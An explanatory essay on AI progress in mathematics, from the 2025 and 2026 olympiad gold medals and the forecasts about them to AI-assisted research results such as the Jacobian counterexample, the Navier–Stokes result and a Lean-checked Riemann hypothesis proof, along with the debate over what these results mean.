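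OpenAI said that its experimental model was not specific to the IMO and had no tools or internet access. Reinforcement learning works most easily on problems with short answers, which a computer can compare with a key, but a proof can run to several pages and take an expert hours to mark. Noam Brown, who had earlier built the poker program Libratus, said that OpenAI had found techniques for work that is hard to check, but the company did not describe them.

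The two companies also had their proofs marked differently. IMO coordinators marked Google's, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI used three former IMO medallists, who had to agree on every mark. In *IMO 2025*, the blogger sragavan99 (2025) called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is not the same as going through the IMO's official channels. Dolinar's statement seems to answer this objection for Google's score, but he also said that the IMO could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped the models.

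Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, raised another difficulty in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. AI models often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, which is like letting a group of students work separately and hand in their best answer. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The extra attempts help only if the model can identify a correct proof, so most of the difficulty moves from finding proofs to checking them.

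Models already available to the public did much worse. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reported in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 points in tests by the project MathArena, and that no other model tested averaged more than 7. The researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems as the unreleased models by taking it through a series of steps, though they had to give it hints on two of the problems. So part of the gap between the public and unreleased models came from how people used them.

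### Burnham's case that the gold taught little

Two weeks after the announcements, Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals showed little about progress in AI. He relied on Evan Chen's Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), on which 5 is easy, 30 is medium-hard, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal". The ratings are one expert's opinion of how hard a problem is for people.

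| 2025 problem | Rating | What it took | The AI solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, combinatorics | 5 | One insight | Replaced the insight with a lot of algebra |
| 2, geometry | 20 | Long, routine work | Worked through it |
| 3, number theory | 25 | Trying the obvious thing | Much like a student's |
| 4, number theory | 15 | Checking many cases | Much like a student's |
| 5, algebra | 15 | Trying the obvious thing | Much like a student's |
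| 6, combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | No correct answer |

AI had already solved harder problems than the first five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The sixth problem was far beyond anything AI had solved. No problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the contest could not test whether the new models were better than the old ones at hard problems. Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

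Problem 3 is an example of what Burnham meant by trying the obvious thing. It concerns functions f, from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers, for which f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. An obvious first step is to let a and b both equal n. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n), and since it divides f(n)^f(n), it must also divide n^n. Trying prime numbers next gives most of the rest of the proof. The models followed this route, as did Chen's own solution.

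The first problem is harder to reconcile with Burnham's argument. It asks about covering a triangle of points with n lines. A person can see that if there are at least four lines, one of them must lie along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, so it is enough to study the case of three lines. The new models needed paragraphs of algebra to prove this, and Burnham notes that no public model in MathArena's test solved the problem. Yet Chen rated it the easiest on the paper. If the ratings can be so wrong about what is hard for a machine, they are weak evidence that the first five problems required nothing new.

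Burnham did see an advance in reliability. Each model submitted one solution to each problem, and all five solutions were free of logical gaps. For example, a model with a 70% chance of proving each of five problems would get all five right only 17% of the time, while one with a 95% chance would do so 77% of the time. A model could therefore go from an average performance to gold without becoming able to solve any new kind of problem.

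He thought this reliability might matter well beyond mathematics, because people in many fields can recognise good work that no computer can check. OpenAI's Alexander Wei also said that the company's model "knew" it had no correct solution to Problem 6. For a researcher using such a model, a report of failure is much more useful than a false proof that takes a day to refute.

### Perfect scores in 2026

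Two Chinese companies, RedNote and Huawei, announced perfect scores after the 2026 contest in Shanghai, where only seven of the 666 students got one. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had a time limit for returning solutions. RedNote said that it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for marking and that the rules banned any human help. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the company's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest of a family of three.

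Other people tested models on the same problems outside the contest:

| Tester | Model | Score | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 42 | Three AI models, with human experts checking one solution per problem |
| Deedy Das, an investor | Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 each | Das reported the scores on LinkedIn |
| Cline, a software company | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | Graders who did not know which model had written each proof |
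| Cline | A DeepSeek model | 30 | The same |

Anthropic gave the fullest account. Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem without any tools, and the three AI judges accepted all 24. Two of the judges were Anthropic's own models, so the check by human experts was important. They gave full marks to all six solutions they read. If all the problems are equally hard, 24 successes in 24 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 88%. At that rate, a model with only one attempt at each problem, like the students, would get a perfect score a little under half the time.

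DeepSeek's score was less impressive but still enough for a gold medal, and the result may matter more to users. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* gives the cost in its title. In 2025 the two companies had reached gold with models that nobody else could use.

Burnham's complaint about the choice of problems applies much less to 2026. The models solved every problem, and the lower threshold for gold suggests that students found the exam harder overall than in 2025. But a perfect score doesn't show whether the proofs were creative, which Burnham had considered the most interesting question. It also can't be improved on, so the contest can no longer rank the best models.

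### Who saw the gold coming?

Most forecasters expected olympiad gold too late:

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of a public forecast | July 2021 | AI gold in 2043 | 18 years too late |
| Alexander Wei | 2021 | 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025 | Far too low |
| Paul Christiano | February 2022 | Less than 8% chance of gold by 2025 | It happened |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | February 2022 | More than 16% chance of gold by 2025 | It happened |
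| Median of the same public forecast | July 2022 | AI gold in 2029 | Four years too late |
| Mikhail Samin | 2023 | More than 70% chance of gold by 2027 | It happened |
| Median of the same public forecast | July 2024 | AI gold in 2026 | One year too late |

Wei made his forecast as a doctoral student, at his supervisor's request, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Four years later he led the work on OpenAI's gold-medal model. MATH is a set of competition problems with short answers. Wei estimates that a strong person needs about a minute for each MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem.

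Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Yudkowsky gave their odds as part of a long argument about how suddenly AI would improve. One way to compare their odds is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. Christiano scores at least 0.92², or 0.85, and Yudkowsky at most 0.84², or 0.71. Yudkowsky did better, but a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

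Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of any contest up to 2025 under the same conditions. His prediction held only because of those conditions, since AlphaProof had solved the hardest problem of 2024 with human translation and far more time than the students had.

Unusually, Christiano had said in advance that a win might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. This doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a win as twice as likely if such AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not. He said he would revise his estimate less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and did not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

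Days before the 2025 contest, Burnham gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems. Two models each solved five. He gave a 5% chance that a model would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, or produce a creative solution. Both models solved Problem 3, so this forecast was wrong as worded, but it was unusually easy for a Problem 3. More than 15% of students solved it, a higher share than for any Problem 3 in the previous ten years.

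The public forecast moved earlier every year, from 2043 to 2029, then 2028, then 2026. Forecasters who had fully accounted for the pace of progress would have moved their date later about as often as earlier. If people had underestimated steady progress, the IMO medals were poor evidence of sudden progress.

### What people said about research in July 2025

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the gold might "end up looking like a 'moon-landing moment' for AI". He was impressed that a next-word predictor, without any tools, had written what he called genuinely creative proofs. Anyone could check whether the proofs were creative by reading them, and Burnham's reading of the five solutions does not support that claim. The rest of Bubeck's case depended on whether the same general model would do well at other tasks, which outsiders could not check until OpenAI released it.

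Marcus and Davis called the comparison preposterous and pointed out that the models had shared 27th place with 45 school students. Before the contest, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had forecast that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and Davis called this "pure fantasy".

They gave three reasons. The only theorem of even moderate importance that an AI system had proved by itself was the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. Olympiad skills are sometimes useful in research but far from the most important ones, and many top scorers become competent rather than outstanding mathematicians. Neither company had explained why its model was so much better than earlier ones, so readers had no good reason to think the methods would work on other problems. The claim about the Robbins conjecture is the easiest to test, because a single important theorem proved by AI alone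 would make it out of date. Schmidt's forecast also had a deadline, in about the middle of 2026.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compared the models to himself as a new student at Cambridge, when he had an IMO gold medal but was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Olympiad problems need only school techniques, while research needs a deep understanding of modern ideas. He called it an open question whether machines would progress from Olympiad problems to research. His comparison is a good reason not to treat a medal as a qualification for research, but it does not show how long the machines would take to get there. Buzzard became a research mathematician after years of study, whereas a language model has already been trained on much of the literature that a student has to learn. His view can be tested by seeing whether AI can use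 ideas from current research as well as solve harder school problems.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the gold "immensely impressive". But he thought it was "obviously not" the case that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Students spend an average of 1.5 hours on each IMO problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt had recently solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning, staying consistent, and learning without a clear definition of success.

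Wei used the same difference in time to measure progress. In a few years, models had gone from solving problems that take a person about six seconds to ones that take a minute, then ten minutes, then 100. Reaching problems that take a year of full-time work, or about 2,000 hours, would require three more tenfold steps. Continued progress of this kind would test Litt's view more clearly than any medal. Litt thought AI might overcome some of the obstacles soon and was fairly likely to overcome all of them during his career. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, sixteen months after his statement.

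## From olympiad problems to research mathematics

Every olympiad problem has a solution that its setters already know and that a good student can write down in a few hours. In research, nobody may know whether a statement is true. AI systems began to settle such questions in the sixteen months after the 2025 gold-medal scores. In an early claim, in October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems, did not know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil deleted it.

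### The First Proof tests

In February 2026, *First Proof* posed ten questions from its authors' own mathematical research. They had solved the questions but had not put the answers online, so no model could look them up. Anyone could try the questions for a week. According to Harvard FAS, AI systems together solved at least six. But some answers were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had helped.

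From June the organisers ran the systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes marking that resembled journal review. Two or three experts read each answer without knowing which system had written it, and an answer passed if it needed only minor corrections. The October test also deducted points for wrong answers, so leaving a problem blank was better than guessing.

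The table combines figures from First Proof (2026), the foundation that runs the tests, with the October entrants' scores from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| System | Solved in June | Solved in October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, academic software that calls OpenAI's model many times | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model alone (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then GPT-6 Astra) | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
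| MerLean, academic software | Not entered | 4 of 10 |
| Siege, Anthropic's software for Claude Opus 5.5 | Not entered | 3 of 10, with five left blank |
| Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | Not entered | 0 of 10 |

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against pooling the two tests because both the problems and the scoring changed. Comparing systems within the same month is safer.

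The June referees found that the answers often explained routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones too briefly. Three systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that its author had already published, and several answers copied the published paper's wording and labels without citing it. Another answer used a new approach that impressed the referees.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

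In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. Erdős thought that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface could grow only slightly faster than n.

Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was also false. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, and Claude Fable 5 worked on it during the football World Cup final.

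The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Even a map of a single number may not be reversible. For example, x² turns both 3 and −3 into 9. Its slope, 2x, is zero at x = 0, where the curve stops falling and starts rising. A polynomial with the same nonzero slope everywhere, such as 5x + 1, is a straight line, so different inputs always give different outputs.

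With several numbers, the Jacobian determinant does the job of the slope. It measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region. The conjecture was that any polynomial map with the same nonzero Jacobian everywhere is reversible. The counterexample turns three numbers, x, y and z, into three others. Writing u for 1 + xy, they are:

a = u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)

b = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

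The Jacobian of this map is −2 everywhere, yet three different inputs give the same output:

| x, y, z | u | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 + 0 = −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −3/2, 13/2 | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| −1, 3/2, 13/2 | −1/2 | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

Anyone who can add fractions can confirm that the map is not reversible. The Jacobian takes longer to work out by hand, but the steps are routine and a computer algebra program can do them almost instantly. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the whole example in the proof checker Isabelle within about a day of the announcement.

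Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian of such a map could have well over a thousand terms besides the constant, all of which cancel in this case. He thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map.

Tao's post also explains why three inputs share an output. If a cubic polynomial is the product of three simple factors, A, B and C, there are three ways to write it as one simple factor times a quadratic: A × BC, B × AC and C × AB. The counterexample is a disguised version of this multiplication. This explanation came after the discovery and is not apparent from the formula.

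### Fluids, and 372 problems at once

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and weather forecasters use them routinely. Whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) showed that it can, because under a suitable smooth force, a fluid at rest can develop a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time.

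About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI's staff did a lot of steering. They chose the problem, gave different groups of copies different versions of it, and passed useful ideas between groups. They also moved computing power to the problem after the model solved a related one about fluids without viscosity. Willison estimates that the output from the whole effort, which covered several famous problems, would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra.

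OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. It later learned that the rumours were about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different fluid problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those tried. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

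Companies usually announce only the problems their models solve, so their announcements don't show the success rate. To measure it, Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom chose a list of 68 open Erdős problems in advance for *FrontierMath Erdős*. Five models tried all the problems, with a budget of $300 for each and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

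### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly the square root of x. One of OpenAI's October papers proved a weaker limit of roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, the paper's limit allows an error of about 10^14, while the Riemann hypothesis would allow about 10^8.

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he had worked on it with Claude for months, and that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

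Nobody had to read 17 million lines to check the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in the library, and several independent checkers confirmed every step. Rubinstein (2026) also checked the proof himself and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume the answer.

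### How the judgements of July 2025 fared

| Judgement | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sébastien Bubeck: the gold might be a "moon-landing moment" for AI | Right about mathematics, too vague to score beyond it |
| Eric Schmidt: "world-class mathematicians" within a year | A few months early for proving theorems, unproven for the rest of the job |
| Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis: Schmidt's forecast was "pure fantasy" | Much too sceptical |
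| Kevin Buzzard: an open question whether machines would progress to research | They did, within a year |
| Daniel Litt: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon | Fair about the evidence at the time, misleading as a guide to timing |

By the time Schmidt's deadline passed in mid-2026, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, but the company's best public model had solved only half of First Proof's June problems. Hardly anyone would have called it a world-class mathematician then, but five months later the description was reasonable, at least for proving theorems.

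Marcus and Davis had argued that AI alone had proved only one theorem of even moderate importance, and that it did so in 1996. OpenAI's October release made that claim out of date. Marcus and Davis had also said that readers had no good reason to expect the gold-medal methods to work elsewhere. This was a fair complaint about the companies' secrecy, but readers who took the lack of evidence to mean the methods would fail elsewhere would have made a bad forecast.

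Buzzard had stressed that research needs modern ideas, and the Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can use them. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

Litt's claim is the hardest to judge, because he was describing what the medals showed in 2025. None of the five olympiad proofs contained any hint of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had listed long-term planning among the obstacles, and Alpöge may have done some of that planning himself.

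### What carried over from the contests

The gold-medal models of 2025 were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English, as were most of the systems later used on research problems. Greg Burnham thought the main advance of 2025 was in reliability, which is especially important for long proofs. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole proof will be right 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will be right 90% of the time.

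More computing also helped. In October, ProofCouncil used GPT-6 Astra as its base model and solved two more problems than the model did alone. It cost $1,888, compared with $36 for the model by itself. Howlett (2026) explains in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that such software keeps a model working when it would otherwise give up or invent an answer. One June problem was solved with a strategy that its own authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. AlphaProof had also won points at the 2024 olympiad with long, tedious arguments. Burnham had doubted that such arguments would work on most interesting mathematics, but they have worked on more of it than he expected.

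Machine checking, which AlphaProof had used in training, was the third thing to carry over. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent writing proofs in Lean solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. A much simpler program, which alternated between writing a proof and running the checker, solved the same nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. So a capable model and a checker seem to account for most of the success.

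In August, Claude also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic says this took eleven days and that people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

According to a paper that Torres summarises, the Lean proof that came with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. A proof checker like Lean can establish that the theorem is true even if the written proof contains errors.

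### What the contests had not tested

A contestant knows that every problem has a solution, and usually a short one. First Proof's problems also had known solutions, with proofs of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of those ten problems, but only two of the 68 open Erdős problems. Part of the difference arises because Adamczewski and Bloom required Lean proofs for the Erdős problems and chose them partly for their difficulty. But an open problem may also have no short solution.

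Contest organizers also choose the problems. In research, people still did most of the choosing in 2026. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI worked from lists of famous problems. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (2026), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the "checklist model" of progress and contrasts it with an open-ended process in which people keep renegotiating what mathematics is for.

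Many mathematicians think the most valuable work comes before there is anything to prove. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Abouzaid and colleagues agree that such work is at least as important as proof, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it.

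Olympiad markers did not assess citation or give points for elegance. Referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in October cited earlier work adequately. Even ProofCouncil, which solved nine problems, received negative marks for a third of its explanations.

### What happened to mathematicians' work

After the Riemann proof became public, people worked to make it readable. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what they had produced by the end of November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17 million lines to about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI models in writing a 265-page guide, which still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. The company Axiom extended the method to a wider family of problems, but its result depends on three published theorems that nobody has yet formalized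 in Lean or otherwise included in the proof.

AI also changed refereeing. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page attempted proof of the same theorem, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. A group of about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one crucial step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

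Tao had argued in the summer that mathematics was moving from "an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance". He wanted the profession to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, checking and finding the right proof of a known result. The first weeks after the Riemann proof fit his forecast, as volunteers rushed to study it. But it is the most famous theorem in the subject, so their interest is little evidence of who will explain the other few hundred.

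Others object to calling such results proofs. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to understand and share a proof, so that nobody has to take it on trust. Their argument concerns what mathematicians should value and does not bear on whether the theorem is true. It has some force while, as Buzzard told McBurnett, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It will have less if the shorter versions and reading guides help people understand why.

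Mathematicians have mixed feelings about AI. Ben Green of Oxford told a Royal Society meeting that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* Kasirzadeh quotes a doctoral student who described "a profound spiritual crisis". Litt was broadly optimistic that mathematics would flourish if mathematicians redesigned their institutions.

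### Marcus's argument that little will follow

Two days after the announcement, Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons to expect little from it elsewhere. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician who also knew AI well, had guided the work for months. Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The proof was also enormous and inelegant, and he had not heard of any new technique or concept in it.

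His main reason was that other fields have no tool like Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had spent several years writing. Formal checking is also difficult outside mathematics. He saw the proof, like Deep Blue's win, as brute force applied in a special-purpose way. He also quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn: "Solving RH doesn't help you negotiate a contract better".

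The point about guidance is right for this proof but weaker for research in general. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In August, Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised a known bound on a related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, including the Riemann hypothesis, and reported a solution only to Navier–Stokes. This is some evidence for Marcus, but not a full test, because OpenAI soon moved most of the agents to Navier–Stokes.

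His remark about new techniques also looks premature. Axiom needed only ten days to reuse the method, though the reuse was within number theory.

### Is it like Deep Blue?

Unlike Deep Blue, Claude and GPT-6 Astra were already in use for other work. Claude Fable 5, which found the Jacobian counterexample, also helped people in METR's November pilot speed up a training script. GPT-6 Astra came second on the harder version of FrontierCode, a test of whether maintainers would accept a model's code.

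However, this shows only that a general model can do mathematics and other work, not that getting better at mathematics makes it better at the other work. OpenAI says that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof performed at an unprecedented level on its benchmarks, but the company names no field other than mathematics. Kahn's point about contracts would be wrong if the training that produced better proofs also produced better contracts, but the mathematical results cannot show whether it did.

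Marcus's comparison fits the Riemann project better than it fits the model. The 17 million lines, like Deep Blue's table of chess patterns, are of no use outside their field.

The lack of a library is a smaller obstacle than Marcus suggests. Alpöge's proof is about eight times the length Marcus gives for Mathlib, and Claude needed only days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. If AI can write formal mathematics this quickly, it could probably write libraries for other subjects with exact rules.

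Lack of verifiability is harder to overcome. Lean could not prove that a drug helps patients, however large its library, because that depends on what happens in people's bodies. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model of the disease, but somebody still has to find out whether the model is right. Even in mathematics, the checks on the Riemann proof worked partly because experts had already agreed on the formal statement.

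Software lies between the two. A proof can guarantee that a program meets its specification, but people often struggle to write down what they want. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. A formal proof would not have detected poor style or a badly chosen specification.

### Uses outside mathematics

In cryptography, programs need large primes to make some kinds of key. Some primality tests are guaranteed to be right only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. In practice, programs repeat a randomised test that wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time. After 40 rounds, the chance of an error is below one in 10^24, so a proof of the hypothesis removes only a negligible risk. Leech and colleagues accordingly rate the practicality of OpenAI's weaker October result as "none".

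The proof doesn't give code-breakers a new method either, because they could already run an algorithm that assumed the hypothesis and see whether it worked. Yates expects no "magical new technology", though he compares the proof to understanding the atom before anyone had nuclear power.

OpenAI points out that the Navier–Stokes equations are used in aircraft design, weather forecasting and the study of blood flow, but it names no design or forecast that its result has improved. The proof shows that the equations can break down under a specially constructed force. It does not give engineers a better way to calculate the flow over a wing.

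The clearest example in software verification came from checking the Riemann proof. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. These formal proofs are a practical use of machine-checked mathematics, but they use none of the year's new theorems, and the Lean and Mathlib communities do not say that AI wrote the proofs.

In one case, the tools have spread to physics before the theorems. Chaudhuri reports that researchers are starting to apply the agent that solved the nine Erdős problems to optimisation and quantum optics. This is direct use outside pure mathematics, though the report includes no measured gain.
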